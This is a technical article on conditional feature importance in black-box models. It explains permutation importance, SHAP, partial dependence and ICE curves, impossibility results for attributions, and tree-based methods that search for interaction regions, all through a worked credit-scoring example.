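# Conditional feature importance in black-box models: tools for exploring it and whether users learn when features matter

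## What it means for a feature to matter only under some conditions

A machine-learning model takes in facts about a case and returns an output, such as a price, a probability or a score. Each of these facts is a feature, such as an applicant's income, the temperature on a given day or a word in a film review. Many of the most accurate models are black boxes. People can see the output for a given case but cannot tell how the model produced it, either because the owner keeps the workings secret or because they are too complicated to follow. *Visualizing the Feature Importance for Black Box Models* (Casalicchio, Molnar and Bischl, 2018) gives neural networks as an example, and notes that life and social scientists often still prefer simpler models because they can interpret them. For people who use black boxes, researchers have built tools that work on any model by changing its inputs and recording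 how its outputs change.

Many of these tools return one number or one curve per feature. This is a problem when a model uses a feature for some cases and ignores it for others. Wang, Katta and colleagues (2026), in *LUCID*, show this with a public dataset of bicycle rentals, where the importance of temperature and humidity changes substantially over the course of a day, though each gets a single overall score. They also point out that different patterns across cases can share the same average, so readers cannot infer the pattern from the average.

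### A credit model with four kinds of applicant

Suppose a lender's model scores loan applicants from two features, income and savings.

| Income | Savings | Share of applicants | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 40% | 80 |
| High | Low | 40% | 80 |
| Low | High | 10% | 70 |
| Low | Low | 10% | 30 |

One applicant in five has low income, half have high savings, and the two features are independent. Changing savings from low to high adds 40 points for a low-income applicant and nothing for a high-income one. The average effect is 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 0 = 8 points, even though no applicant gains 8 points. A different model that added 8 points for every applicant with high savings would have the same average effect.

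The credit model contains a feature interaction, which means that the effect of one feature on the output depends on the value of another. Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021), in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*, define it more generally as any non-additive effect of several features, and give the phrase "not good" as an example from text: neither word alone carries the negative sentiment of the pair. For the credit model the interaction fits on one line. Let H be 1 for high income and 0 otherwise, and S be 1 for high savings and 0 otherwise. Then

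score = 30 + 50H + 40S − 40HS.

The last term is the interaction. The effect of savings is the total coefficient on S, 40 − 40H, which is 40 points when income is low and zero when income is high.

Most interactions are less extreme than this. The textbook chapter *Feature Interaction* describes a model of house prices in which a big house costs 100,000 more than a small one in a bad location and 200,000 more in a good one. House size interacts with location but matters in both places, whereas savings in the credit model matter only on one side of the income line. A feature's importance can also depend on its own value, without any interaction. In another chapter of the same textbook, *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)*, a model of bicycle rentals predicts more rentals as the day gets warmer, up to about 20 degrees, after which the curve flattens. Conditions that involve a second feature are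 harder to spot, because a plot of the first feature alone may not show them.

Explanations of a model also differ in how many cases they cover. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over all cases, and a local explanation describes one prediction, such as the score of 30 for a particular applicant. Neither identifies a condition by itself, because the global explanation averages over applicants on both sides of the income line and the local one covers a single applicant on one side. An explanation can also cover a region, which is a part of the input space defined by conditions on features, such as "applicants with low income". *Regional Explanations* (2026) proposes one of several methods that search for such regions automatically. The method is meant to avoid the instability of local explanations while keeping detail that global ones lose.

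### What five kinds of explanation report

To compute permutation importance, an analyst shuffles the savings column among the applicants, leaves income alone, and measures how much worse the model does. Leo Breiman introduced the idea in 2001 for random forests, which combine many decision trees. Casalicchio and colleagues reserve "importance" for measures like this one, which compare predictions with true outcomes, and use "effect" for measures based only on the predictions. Wang and colleagues use a version that compares the new prediction with the old one. The two versions agree if the model's scores are exactly right, which this example assumes. After a shuffle, half the applicants end up with the savings level they already had. A low-income applicant's score therefore moves by 40 points half the time, or 20 on average, and a high-income applicant's score never moves. Averaged over all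 applicants, the importance of savings is 4 points (160 if the analyst squares the changes, as many do). Savings also have an importance of 4 points in the model that gives every saver 8 points.

SHAP is a local method, probably the one most readers know. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) start from a base value, the model's average output, and reveal the features of one case one at a time. Each feature gets credit for the change in the expected output when it is revealed. Since that change can depend on which features came before, SHAP averages it over all possible orders. The base value plus the scores always equals the model's output. In the credit example the base value is 74, so the scores for income and savings must add up to −44 for a low-income applicant without savings and to +6 for anyone with high income. Savings get a small non-zero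 score even for high-income applicants, whose result savings cannot change. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of splitting the total satisfies three properties they consider desirable. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes, the proof assumes a rule for what the model would output when only some of the features are known, and the choice of rule affects the scores.

A partial dependence plot shows the average prediction as one feature changes. The plot for savings shows the average score with every applicant's savings set to low, then with them all set to high. It rises from 70 to 78, which is the average effect of 8 points, and someone who sees only the plot would reasonably conclude that savings help everybody a little. A partial dependence plot can also hide a strong effect almost completely. In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013)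 simulated 1,000 cases in which the outcome fell by 5 for each unit of a feature when another feature was negative, and rose by 5 when it was positive. They trained a model on the data, and the plot was close to flat, so the feature appeared to have no influence even though it strongly affected nearly every prediction.

Goldstein and colleagues proposed individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves as the remedy. Each curve shows the model's output for one case as one feature varies and the rest stay fixed, and the partial dependence plot is the average of these curves. With 100 typical applicants, the ICE plot for savings has 80 flat lines that overlap at an output of 80, and 20 lines that climb from 30 to 70. This is a large improvement because the reader can see at once that there are two groups, but the lines don't show who is in which group. Goldstein and colleagues had this problem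 with a model of Boston house prices, where the age of the homes raised the predicted price in some districts and lowered it in others. They coloured the lines by the number of rooms and found that age mostly went with higher predictions where homes had more rooms than the median, and with lower ones elsewhere. This worked because they had picked a useful feature to colour by. With two features there is only one candidate, but with fifty the reader has to guess a lot.

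A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to a case that would change the model's output. Suppose the lender approves scores of 60 and above. An applicant with low income and low savings, refused at 30, could receive the explanation "with high savings you would have scored 70 and got the loan". This is true, and more useful to that person than any of the numbers above. A high income would also have been enough. But because the explanation holds income fixed, it does not show that high savings would change the decision only because the applicant's income is low. For a high-income applicant, no change in savings alone would alter the decision. If that applicant also has high savings, a fall to low income alone would leave the score at 70, and only losing both the high income and the high savings would lead to a refusal.

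### Two meanings of "conditional"

People use the word "conditional" for two different quantities, which causes a lot of confusion. In the plain sense, conditional importance is how much a feature matters within a stated condition. For example, savings have a permutation importance of 20 points among low-income applicants and 0 among high-income applicants.

Conditional permutation importance is a statistical notion, and it is usually a single number for the whole population. It measures how much a feature adds once the information in the other features is taken into account. Wang and colleagues write the ordinary and the conditional version in almost the same way. Let Z be the feature of interest, X all the others, g the model and ℓ a measure of the difference between two predictions. Both versions are the average of

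ℓ( g(Z′, X), g(Z, X) ),

where Z′ is a replacement value for Z. The ordinary version draws Z′ from all the values of Z in the data. The conditional version draws it only from values that are plausible given X. In practice, according to *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023), this means keeping the part of the feature that depends on the others and shuffling the part that does not.

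There are good reasons to use conditional permutation importance. Ordinary shuffling can produce cases that do not exist, like the person two metres tall and under 50 kilograms in the chapter on partial dependence plots, and a model's predictions for such cases matter little. *Relative Feature Importance* (2020) also reports the criticism that ordinary shuffling overestimates the importance of correlated features. But conditional permutation importance does not show when a feature matters. In the credit example, income and savings are independent, so every savings level is plausible for every applicant, and the conditional permutation importance of savings is 4, the same as the ordinary one. Despite its name, this score does not account for the income condition.

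The two notions can also disagree completely. Suppose the lender's data has a third column, a bank statement that always matches the savings entry, and the model ignores it. Given the statement, only one savings level is plausible, so the conditional permutation importance of savings drops to zero for everyone. This includes the low-income applicants, whose scores would still move by 40 points if someone edited the savings entry. Wang and colleagues list three reasons why their importance score for a single case, which uses the same kind of replacement, can be zero: the model does not use the feature for this case, the other features already determine it, or all its plausible values lead to the same output. Only the second applies to the low-income applicants here, so their zero reflects the data rather than how the model uses savings. Similarly, if temperature and season largely predict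 each other, each can get a low score even though the model depends heavily on the two together, which is why Wang and colleagues also compute scores for groups of features.

One measure can combine both notions. Wang and colleagues propose a conditional permutation importance that is calculated for one case at a time. With squared differences, and without the bank statement, it is 800 for every low-income applicant and 0 for everyone else. The 800 is the sum of the variance of the scores the applicant could plausibly have received (30 or 70), which is 400, and the squared distance of the actual score from their average of 50, which is also 400. Averaged over all applicants, the importance is again 160. Anyone who sorted the individual importance values by income would find the condition, but they would have to think of doing so.

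Molnar, König and colleagues (2023), in *Model-agnostic feature importance and effects with dependent features*, combine the notions differently, by dividing the data into groups and shuffling only within each group. *Conditional Feature Importance for Mixed Data* (2022) describes the result as conditional importance globally and ordinary importance within each group. Molnar and colleagues tried the method on a random forest that predicted daily bicycle rentals from 731 days of weather and calendar data. Shuffling temperature within four groups of days, they found it important in winter, spring and autumn, much less so in summer, and of zero importance on summer days with humidity above about 67%. These four separate numbers are conditional importance in the plain sense, and their average, weighted by group size, estimates the conditional permutation importance for the whole year.

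Molnar and colleagues form groups by predicting the feature of interest from the other features, so temperature is split by season because season predicts temperature. This does not help in the credit example. Income does not predict savings, so the procedure would not split the applicants and would report a single importance of 4 for savings. Molnar and colleagues also give a theorem that, when a feature is independent of the others, its importance in each group has the same expected value as its overall importance. The proof treats each group as a random sample of everybody, so the theorem is right for groups formed at random but cannot be right for groups divided by income, where the values are 20 and 0 against an overall 4.

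(The "conditional" in individual conditional expectation is a third usage. As Molnar and colleagues explain, it refers to holding an individual case fixed, not to conditioning on certain features.)

### What it would take to have learned the condition

Tsang and colleagues adopt a definition of interpretability as the "degree to which an observer can understand the causes of a prediction". Interpretability in this sense depends partly on the observer, who has to learn the condition under which a feature matters. Including that condition in an explanation isn't enough to ensure this. Three signs would show that the observer had learned it.

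The most direct sign that users have learned when a feature matters is that they can state the condition, for example that savings count only when income is low. This is a demanding test, since people can pick up a pattern from examples without being able to put it into words. Users can also repeat the condition without knowing whether savings are worth 4 points or 40.

So they should also be able to predict the model's output for new cases, called a simulation task, on both sides of the condition. Testing both sides matters because someone can do well overall without having learned the condition. Someone who knows the average score for each income level, 80 and 50, but nothing about savings would be exactly right about every high-income applicant. On a test that drew applicants at random, they would get four out of five correct, with an average error of only 4 points. Someone who has read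 the partial dependence plot and believes that savings are worth 8 points to everyone would guess 76 or 84 for high-income applicants and 46 or 54 for low-income ones, for an average error of 6.4. The person who read the plot does worse than the one who ignored savings on average error, but better on average squared error (64 against 80). Neither has learned the condition, and only questions about low-income applicants, with and without savings, would clearly reveal that.

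The remaining sign is restraint in applying a finding to other cases. Suppose a loan officer sees that more savings would raise one refused applicant's score from 30 to 70. This local finding is correct, but the officer would be wrong to tell a high-income applicant to save more to improve their score, because the finding does not hold for that applicant. The officer can avoid this mistake without knowing the condition. After a single local explanation, the right answer to "would savings help this other applicant?" is often "I can't tell", and a test that does not allow that answer will count some lucky guesses as understanding.

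People can feel that they understand a model without knowing when its features matter. A bar chart with a long bar for income and a shorter one for savings is easy to read, and someone could honestly rate their understanding of the model as high after seeing it, even though the chart shows no conditions. Researchers therefore distinguish people's ratings of their own understanding from objective understanding, which is how well they answer questions about the model that have right answers.

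Learning the condition is also different from making better decisions with the model's help. An officer can decide well by copying a good model's recommendations without learning anything about savings. If the model is bad, an officer who knows exactly how it treats savings may still not know whom to lend to. The chapter on partial dependence plots notes that changing a feature shows what causes the model's prediction to change, which need not be what causes things to change in the real world. The model adds 40 points for low-income savers, but the lender would have to look at the loans themselves to find out whether those savers repay more often.

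## What theory says attribution scores cannot tell

Much of the theory about feature attribution concerns SHAP, and the credit model is small enough for readers to work out its SHAP values by hand. Below, "score" means the lender's credit score, and "attribution" means the number SHAP gives a feature.

### How SHAP divides up a score

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a group among the players. Methods like SHAP, as Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues explain in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), treat the features as the players and the model's output as the winnings. A coalition is then a set of features that the method has already revealed. Let v(T) be the model's average output when the features in coalition T have the applicant's values and the remaining features vary as they do in the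 data. With n features, the attribution of feature j is

φ(j) = Σ [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T ∪ {j}) − v(T) ],

where the sum runs over every coalition T that leaves out j. The second bracket is the change in the average output when the method reveals j after the features in T. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in T come before j.

Two features have only two possible orders, so the attribution of savings is

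½ [ v(savings) − v(nothing) ] + ½ [ v(income, savings) − v(income) ].

An applicant with low income and high savings scores 70. The average score is 74 when neither feature is known. It is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 70 = 78 when only the high savings are known, and 50, halfway between 70 and 30, when only the low income is known. Savings therefore get ½ × (78 − 74) + ½ × (70 − 50) = +12, and income gets ½ × (50 − 74) + ½ × (70 − 78) = −16. The two add up to −4, the difference between this applicant's score and the overall average of 74.

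The +12 does not match the effect of any change the applicant could make. Losing the savings would lower the score by 40 points. For a saver with high income, the same calculation gives savings an attribution of ½ × (78 − 74) + ½ × (80 − 80) = +2, although no change in savings alone can alter that applicant's score.

| Income | Savings | Score | Attribution of income | Attribution of savings | Change in score if savings switch |
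|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 80 | +4 | +2 | 0 |
| High | Low | 80 | +8 | −2 | 0 |
| Low | High | 70 | −16 | +12 | −40 |
| Low | Low | 30 | −32 | −12 | +40 |

The +2 comes entirely from the order in which savings come first. At that point the method has not yet revealed the applicant's income, so it averages over everybody, including the one applicant in five whose savings matter. In this example, a saver's attribution for savings is always

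(effect of savings at the applicant's own income + average effect of savings) / 4.

For a low-income saver this is (40 + 8) / 4 = 12, and for a high-income saver (0 + 8) / 4 = 2. So the average over coalitions mixes the applicant's own situation with situations on the other side of the income line. It also depends on who else applies. If half the applicants had low income instead of a fifth, the average effect would rise from 8 to 20 points and the two attributions would become 15 and 5, even though the model and each applicant's score would be the same.

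The Shapley value is attractive partly because it gives nothing to a "dummy" player, which Kumar and colleagues define as one that adds nothing to any coalition. Savings add nothing once the high income is known, but they do add something before that, so the rule does not apply to them.

Analysts often rank features globally by the average absolute value of their attributions. For savings, this average is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 4. In the rival model that gives every saver 8 points, each savings attribution is +4 or −4, so the average is also 4. Like permutation importance, this average cannot distinguish the two models.

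Some critics think these examples show that Shapley values are inadequate for explaining predictions. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that features irrelevant to a prediction can have non-zero Shapley values and that relevant ones can have a value of zero. In this literature, a feature is relevant, roughly, if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. A high income alone guarantees a score of 80, so savings are irrelevant for high-income applicants, yet their attribution for savings is +2 or −2. To see how a relevant feature can get zero, suppose savings still added 40 points for low-income applicants but took away 60 from high-income ones. The average effect would be −40, and a low-income saver's attribution for savings would be (40 − 40) / 4 = 0.

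*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) traces the problem partly to the coalitions. Any group of players can form in a game, but some sets of features should not count when explaining a prediction, such as the set without income in the credit example. The paper concludes that Shapley values are "fundamentally flawed" for explanation, which seems too strong. The question of why an applicant is 6 points above the average is partly about the other applicants, so the answer can reasonably depend on them. The mistake is to use that answer to predict what would happen if the applicant's savings changed.

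### Different models, same attributions

This prediction is possible if the model is simple enough. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives a feature's attribution in such a model as its coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. Half the applicants have high savings, so an attribution of +12 for a saver would mean a coefficient of 12 / 0.5 = 24. A reader who knew that the model was linear could correctly conclude that losing the savings would lower the score by 24 points.

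That conclusion is wrong for the lender's model, and a reader could not tell this from the attributions. SHAP gives identical results for the low-income saver under all three models below.

| Income | Savings | Lender's model | Linear model | Reversed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 80 | 90 | 105 |
| High | Low | 80 | 66 | 45 |
| Low | High | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Low | Low | 30 | 46 | 70 |

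All three models have an average score of 74 and give the low-income saver 70, with attributions of −16 for income and +12 for savings. If this applicant lost the savings, the score would fall by 40 points under the lender's model, by 24 under the linear model and not at all under the reversed model, where savings matter only for people with high incomes. Under a fourth model with the same attributions, the score would rise by 20 points. So one applicant's attributions do not show how large the effect of savings is, whether it raises or lowers the score, or whether it occurs at low or high incomes.

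### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved a general result of this kind for attribution methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the attributions for a case add up to the model's output minus a reference value, such as the average output. Linearity, as the argument uses it, means that if a model is a sum of separate terms, one for each feature, each feature's attribution comes only from its own term. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients, a method popular for neural networks that adds up the model's slope along a straight line from a reference case to the case being explained.

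The user's task is to infer how the output changes when a feature changes. For example, given the attributions for one applicant, the user might decide whether slightly higher savings would raise the score. Any rule for deciding, such as "say yes if the attribution of savings is positive", has one success rate when the right answer is yes and another when it is no. Tossing a coin achieves 50% on each, and always saying yes achieves 100% and 0%, so both methods total 100% without any knowledge of the model. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that if the class of possible models is moderately rich, no rule based on complete and linear attributions can guarantee a higher total.

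A model with one feature shows why. Suppose savings, in thousands, are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the applicant has 50. By completeness, the attribution is the output at 50 minus the average output. Two models both give this applicant a score of 60, but between 45 and 55, one adds a point for each extra thousand and the other subtracts a point. A tenth of applicants fall in this range, and their average score is 60 in both models. Both curves can bend outside the range so that everyone else averages 50. The overall average is then 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 50 = 51, and savings get +9 in both models, although more savings would help the applicant in one and hurt in the other. If everyone else averaged 70 instead, both attributions would be −9. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because someone can build a model from one such curve per feature and adjust each attribution separately.

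The construction requires a class of models flexible enough to change far from the applicant without changing nearby. According to Bilodeau and colleagues, neural networks easily meet this requirement. The reference data must also include values outside the neighbourhood, because the adjustment is made there. The theorem assumes continuous features, so the credit table, whose features take only two values, illustrates the problem but is not an instance of the theorem. For SHAP, the proof covers the version most people use, which fills in unrevealed features without regard to the revealed ones.

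SHAP has both completeness and linearity, so *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) overstates this result by describing it as a proof that the two cannot coexist. The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every model in the class, but leaves open how often attributions mislead people about the models that companies actually train. Many of those models may be fairly smooth, with attributions that point in the right direction most of the time. But a user cannot tell from the attributions alone whether a given model is one of them, and would have to examine the model's behaviour directly to check.

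The problem extends beyond complete and linear methods. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) start with all the models a user considers possible and keep those that give the observed output for the case. From these, they keep only the models that would also produce the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if this second step leaves a less complex set of models. They use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a set can match random labels. If the remaining models can match random labels as well as before, the explanation has ruled out very little about how the model treats other cases.

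By this standard, SHAP is not informative about decision trees in general, but it is informative about shallow trees, which reach an answer after a few steps. Gradient explanations, which report the model's slope at one point, are informative about linear models, because the output and slope at one point determine the whole function. They stop being informative if the model may also have tiny, steep wiggles, because the slope can then be changed by altering the model only in a tiny area around that point. Counterfactual explanations are not informative about differentiable functions in general, but they become informative if there is a limit on how fast the output can change.

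Günther and colleagues call current local explanations "meaningless" without an assurance that the model is simple or that the explanation holds for nearby cases, and they doubt that such explanations would satisfy the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act. They emphasise that how informative an explanation is depends heavily on what the user already knows. The same explanation can be informative to someone who knows that the model is a shallow tree and uninformative to someone who does not. Even an informative explanation may not identify the model. All three models in the table above are trees of depth at most two, yet the low-income saver's attributions do not distinguish them. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers disclose how simple or robust a model is, or explain a whole region around the case, as regional methods try to do.

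### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues also point out that repeated queries to a model can answer a well-defined question about its behaviour, and that with enough queries the answer becomes as reliable as the user likes. For example, to find out whether this low-income saver would score less without the savings, a user can enter the same applicant with low savings. This single query distinguishes three models that the attributions could not, because the lender's model returns 30, the linear model 46 and the reversed model 70.

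SHAP also queries the model. To calculate the attributions for the low-income saver, it used all four outputs in the credit table, which together fully show the income condition. Averaging those outputs into two numbers then removed that information.

In what-if exploration, a user edits an applicant's details and watches the score. Each edit is a direct query to the model, so in principle this can supply information that attributions leave out. That is a good theoretical reason to give people such tools, but it concerns only what the tools make available, because the theorem about queries assumes that someone has already asked the right question.

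In the credit example, a loan officer who edits a high-income applicant's savings will see the score stay at 80. Savings don't affect this applicant's score, but the officer could easily conclude that the model ignores savings altogether. To find the condition, the officer would have to change the income to low and then edit the savings again. *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) uses this comparison to test for feature interaction. The test measures the effect of one feature at two values of another and subtracts one effect from the other. Here the effect of savings is 80 − 80 = 0 at high income and 70 − 30 = 40 at low income. The difference is not zero, so the features interact.

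Four queries were enough because there were only two features. With more, the result for income and savings could depend on the applicant's age, employer or address, so a thorough test would have to repeat the comparison at every combination of the other features. With 50 features that take two values each, this means 2^48 combinations, or about 281 trillion, for a single pair. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu avoid this by checking only two combinations, the case's own values and a neutral baseline that stands for the absence of information. They assume that complicated interactions among a mixture of the two are unlikely. This leaves 1,225 pairs to check, which is easy for a computer but would be a lot of work for a loan officer.

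Direct queries in general have the same difficulty. Bilodeau and colleagues found that the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. Trying ten values of each feature takes 10 queries for one feature, 100 for two and a million for six. What-if exploration therefore works well for a narrow question about one applicant, such as "what if my savings were higher?", but poorly for an open question such as "when do savings matter?", unless the user already has a good guess about the condition.

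An edit can also describe an applicant who could not exist. If the data includes the bank statement that always matches the savings entry, a user who raises the entry without changing the statement creates a case that never occurs, and the model's output for it may be arbitrary. The same problem arises whenever SHAP fills in a feature that it has not yet revealed.

### What to put in place of an unrevealed feature

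The two common ways to fill in unrevealed features differ in the same way as ordinary and conditional permutation importance. Marginal replacement draws their values from the whole dataset, while conditional replacement draws them only from cases that match the revealed features. Both give the same attributions in the original credit example, so choosing the right one would not have recovered the income condition. They give different attributions when features carry information about each other.

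Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) give a small example in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. A model has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs the first one. In the data the two inputs are always equal, and each value occurs half the time. When both are 1, the output is ½ above average. With marginal replacement, the first input gets the whole ½ and the second gets nothing. With conditional replacement, each gets ¼ even though the model ignores the second input, because revealing the second input also reveals the first.

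The bank statement has the same effect on the low-income saver, if the model ignores it:

| Replacement | Income | Savings entry | Bank statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | −16 | +12 | 0 |
| Conditional | −13⅓ | +4⅔ | +4⅔ |

Under conditional replacement, savings lose more than half their attribution to a column that the model does not use. The entry and the statement together get 9⅓, less than the 12 that savings would get if the analyst left the statement out, and income's attribution also changes. Kumar and colleagues point out that, in general, adding or removing a duplicate column changes the attributions even though the model treats every real case the same. They warn that if one column is a sensitive feature and the other a harmless-looking duplicate, two fairness audits of effectively the same model could produce different numbers.

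Janzing and colleagues argue that marginal replacement is correct for a causal reason. Attribution concerns how the model's output responds to its inputs, and the inputs are just entries in a form. An analyst can set the savings entry to any value without changing the applicant's income or bank statement, whatever caused those in the real world. Marginal replacement calculates exactly the average output after such an intervention. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional replacement and used marginal replacement as an approximation because it was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues think SHAP should have been defined with marginal replacement, and they wrote partly to discourage people from "improving" SHAP by approximating the original definition more closely.

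The drawback of marginal replacement is that it relies on the model's behaviour in cases that do not exist. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with three features, the third of which is always the product of the other two. If the method gives the model the actual values of the first two and draws the third from the whole dataset, the third will almost certainly not equal their product. No such case appeared in the training data, so the model has to extrapolate, and its output may have little to do with what it learned. According to Kumar and colleagues, Hooker and Mentch showed in 2019 that importance measures based on shuffling are very sensitive to how a model extrapolates.

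The effect can be large. Suppose the lender's model is changed only to output 0 whenever the savings entry and the bank statement disagree. They never disagree for real applicants, so every real applicant's score stays the same. But marginal replacement often creates mismatches, so the low-income saver's attributions change from −16 for income, +12 for savings and 0 for the statement to −12, +4 and +4. A dishonest developer could exploit this. Kumar and colleagues cite Slack and others (2020), who built models that discriminate on realistic cases but behave differently on the artificial cases that a common version of SHAP generates, so that the explanations look fair.

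Conditional replacement avoids these artificial cases, but exact calculation requires a separate distribution for every possible set of revealed features, which means 2^50 distributions for 50 features. The analyst has to estimate these distributions with additional models, which may themselves be wrong. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two kinds of replacement a "catch-22".

Duplicate features cause trouble even if the analyst accepts marginal replacement. Two training runs on the same data could produce one model that uses the savings entry and another that uses the bank statement. Their scores for real applicants would be identical, but the +12 would move from one column to the other. Caraker and colleagues claim that rankings of strongly correlated features can flip up to half the time on retraining, and that 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed show some of this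 instability. The paper is a preprint by independent researchers, so the exact percentage deserves some caution, but the basic mechanism is hard to dispute. They do not blame SHAP, which correctly describes each model, but it is a mistake to read one model's attributions as a finding about the data.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) point out in *The many Shapley values for model explanation* that, despite the uniqueness proof, the Shapley value can be applied to a model in many ways that give different results. The best defence of having several versions is that they can be used to answer different questions.

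Marginal attributions suit someone who wants to know which features the model uses, while conditional attributions also reflect what a feature reveals about the output through other features. An investigator who suspects that a lender is using postcodes as a stand-in for race might well prefer conditional attributions. If the model never sees race, the marginal attribution of race is correctly zero, but that doesn't help the investigator. A conditional attribution can give race credit even though the model doesn't use it. This looked like a mistake in the bank statement example, but here it is the information the investigator wants.

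*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) also considers a feature's total effect on the prediction, including the effect it has by changing other features. If a higher income leads people to save more, a pay rise affects the prediction directly and through savings, and the method reports the two parts separately. A related proposal by Frye and others averages only over feature orders in which causes come before their effects. Kumar and colleagues object that its results are sensitive to what the analyst already believes about the causes. A lender who wanted these attributions would have to say whether income affects savings, savings affect income, or something else affects both. The lender could not learn this by querying the credit model.

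## Methods that find the conditions, tested where the answer is known

The simplest way to measure conditional importance is to shuffle a feature as usual and average the resulting increase in error separately for each group. In the credit model, using squared error, savings has an importance of 800 among low-income applicants and 0 among the rest, a difference not visible in the overall figure of 160.

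This was easy because the example came with the right groups. An analyst with fifty features doesn't know whether to compare applicants by income, age or postcode, so researchers have built algorithms that search for the groups. They often test these algorithms on data simulated from a formula they wrote, so they know which features matter in each group.

### One curve for each case

In 2018, Casalicchio and colleagues introduced individual conditional importance (ICI) curves, which are a useful starting point for such a search. These resemble ICE curves but show the change in error instead of the prediction. To draw one applicant's curve, an analyst replaces the applicant's savings with each value in the data and records how much the error rises. For a low-income saver, the curve is at 0 for high savings (the true value) and at 40² = 1,600 for low savings. The average over the savings levels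 in the data is 800, which is the importance of savings for that applicant. Every high-income applicant has a flat curve at 0.

The average of all these curves is a partial importance curve, and the average height of that curve is the ordinary permutation importance. In the credit example, the partial importance curve is flat at 160, so it hides the income condition just as a partial dependence plot does. But once the analyst has a value for each applicant, they can average the values by income group, or any other group, without querying the model again.

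Casalicchio and colleagues tested this on data in which one feature had a coefficient of 11 and another a coefficient of 1, with a third feature, a two-position switch, determining which had which. They trained a random forest on 10,000 cases and calculated importance on 100 test sets of 100 cases each. Over all cases, the two features were almost equally important. With the switch in one position, the first feature scored about 152 and the second about 1.4, and in the other position the scores swapped. A model that had learned the formula perfectly would have scored 242 and 2. Because importance describes the trained model rather than the formula behind the data, the lower scores probably mean that the forest learned a weaker effect than the true one.

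The analyst still has to think of the switch, and the partial importance curve can be a poor guide to where to look. In a model of Boston house prices, the curve for the share of "lower status" residents suggested that this feature mattered more below 10%. But when Casalicchio and colleagues kept only the areas below 10%, the feature's importance fell from 32.0 to 10.4, while that of the number of rooms rose from 15.6 to 29.6. The results differ because the height of the curve at 8% shows how much the error rises when every area is given the value 8%, including areas where the true share is 30%. Shuffling the feature among areas below 10% only swaps one low value for another, which raises the error less.

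### How an algorithm finds a split

Most methods that search for regions grow a decision tree. They try many ways of dividing the cases in two, keep the best one, and repeat within each part. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) generalizes several earlier methods, including VINE, which groups similar ICE curves. GRANITE chooses its splits by how much different explanation methods disagree.

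The low-income saver's SHAP value of +12 for savings is the average of +4, when SHAP reveals savings first, and +20, when it has already revealed income. Herbinger and colleagues call the +4 the pure effect and the +20 the full effect. Three reasonable methods thus give three different answers. Herbinger and colleagues prove that when methods fill in unrevealed features in the same way, differences of this kind come only from interactions. Disagreement between such methods is therefore a sign of interactions, and the methods agree inside a region that has none.

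| Applicant | Pure effect of savings | SHAP | Full effect of savings | All three, within the applicant's income group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, high savings | +4 | +12 | +20 | +20 |
| High income, high savings | +4 | +2 | 0 | 0 |

The algorithm needs a single number for the amount of disagreement in a group of cases. One option is to square the gap between each feature's full and pure effects, add up the squares for all features and average over the cases. For savings, the gap is 16 points for low-income applicants and 4 points for high-income ones, so the average square is 0.2 × 256 + 0.8 × 16 = 64. Income also contributes 64, for a total of 128.

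The algorithm then tries candidate splits. Splitting applicants by whether they applied in the morning or the afternoon leaves a disagreement of 128 in each half, which is no improvement. Splitting them by income reduces the disagreement to zero, because savings have the same effect on everyone within each income group.

But dividing them by savings also reduces the disagreement to zero. A high income adds 10 points for savers and 50 for non-savers. "Savings matter only when income is low" and "income matters much more without savings" both correctly describe this interaction, and this measure does not distinguish between them. An analyst who wants to know when savings matter has to measure disagreement about savings only and forbid splits on savings.

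For numerical features, the algorithm also has to choose where to cut. Herbinger and colleagues try up to 40 cut points per feature by default. To avoid querying the model again for each one, they first build a table. For every pair of cases, they give one case the other's value of a feature and record the model's output. With 1,000 cases, the table contains a million outputs per feature, and evaluating each candidate split only requires averaging different parts of it.

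Without a stopping rule, the algorithm would keep splitting until each region held a single case, where nothing varies, so all methods agree. Herbinger and colleagues therefore limit the depth of the tree and require at least 20 cases in each region. A penalty for each extra region then removes splits that reduced disagreement too little.

A tree built one split at a time can also miss a condition that depends on two features together. Suppose savings counted only for applicants who were either self-employed or new customers, but not both. Suppose also that half the applicants were self-employed and, independently, half were new customers. An algorithm that evaluated splits only by the effect of savings would gain nothing from splitting by employment or customer type alone, because the effect would vary just as much within each resulting group as among all applicants. It would take both splits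 to reveal the condition.

### Does agreement mean the regions are right?

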